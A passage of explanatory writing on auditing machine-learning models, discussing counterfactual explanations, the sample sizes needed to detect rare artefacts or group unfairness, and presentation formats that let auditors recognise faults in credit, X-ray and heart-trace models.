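As in the dog-breed ratings, the doctors could sense a problem but needed a suspicion from elsewhere to identify it. A bank could easily supply some of these suspicions by telling its auditor how many applicants of each kind were in the training data, and Suresh and colleagues recommend something similar for doctors. They also suggest that software could generate counterfactuals to give users ideas for what to edit. This is perhaps the best argument for counterfactuals in an audit, because a search through all the features may turn up one, such as the day of application, that nobody would have thought to check. The auditor would still have to recognise that it is a bad reason for a decision.

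Auditors also need to see enough cases. If a tag appears on 2% of X-rays, an auditor who inspects 20 at random has only a 33% chance of seeing at least one. She would need to inspect about 150 for a 95% chance, and a single tagged X-ray might not make her suspicious. Unfairness between groups can take even more cases to detect. If the model refuses 50% of applicants in one district and 40% in another, she would need nearly 400 applicants from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with an ordinary significance test. Few people would read 800 explanations carefully, so a table of refusal rates is a better tool for this than explanations of single decisions. Explanations become useful afterwards, when she wants to know whether the model would have treated two particular applicants alike.

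The format also has to show the fault in terms a person can recognise. The features in a credit file have names, so "living elsewhere would have led to approval" is easy to understand. In a picture, the same kind of fault may be a blur that no heatmap can point to. Overlaid heart traces worked because doctors already read such curves, and even medical students could see when the lines didn't match. An edited picture with the blur removed might also show the fault, if someone thought to ask for it.
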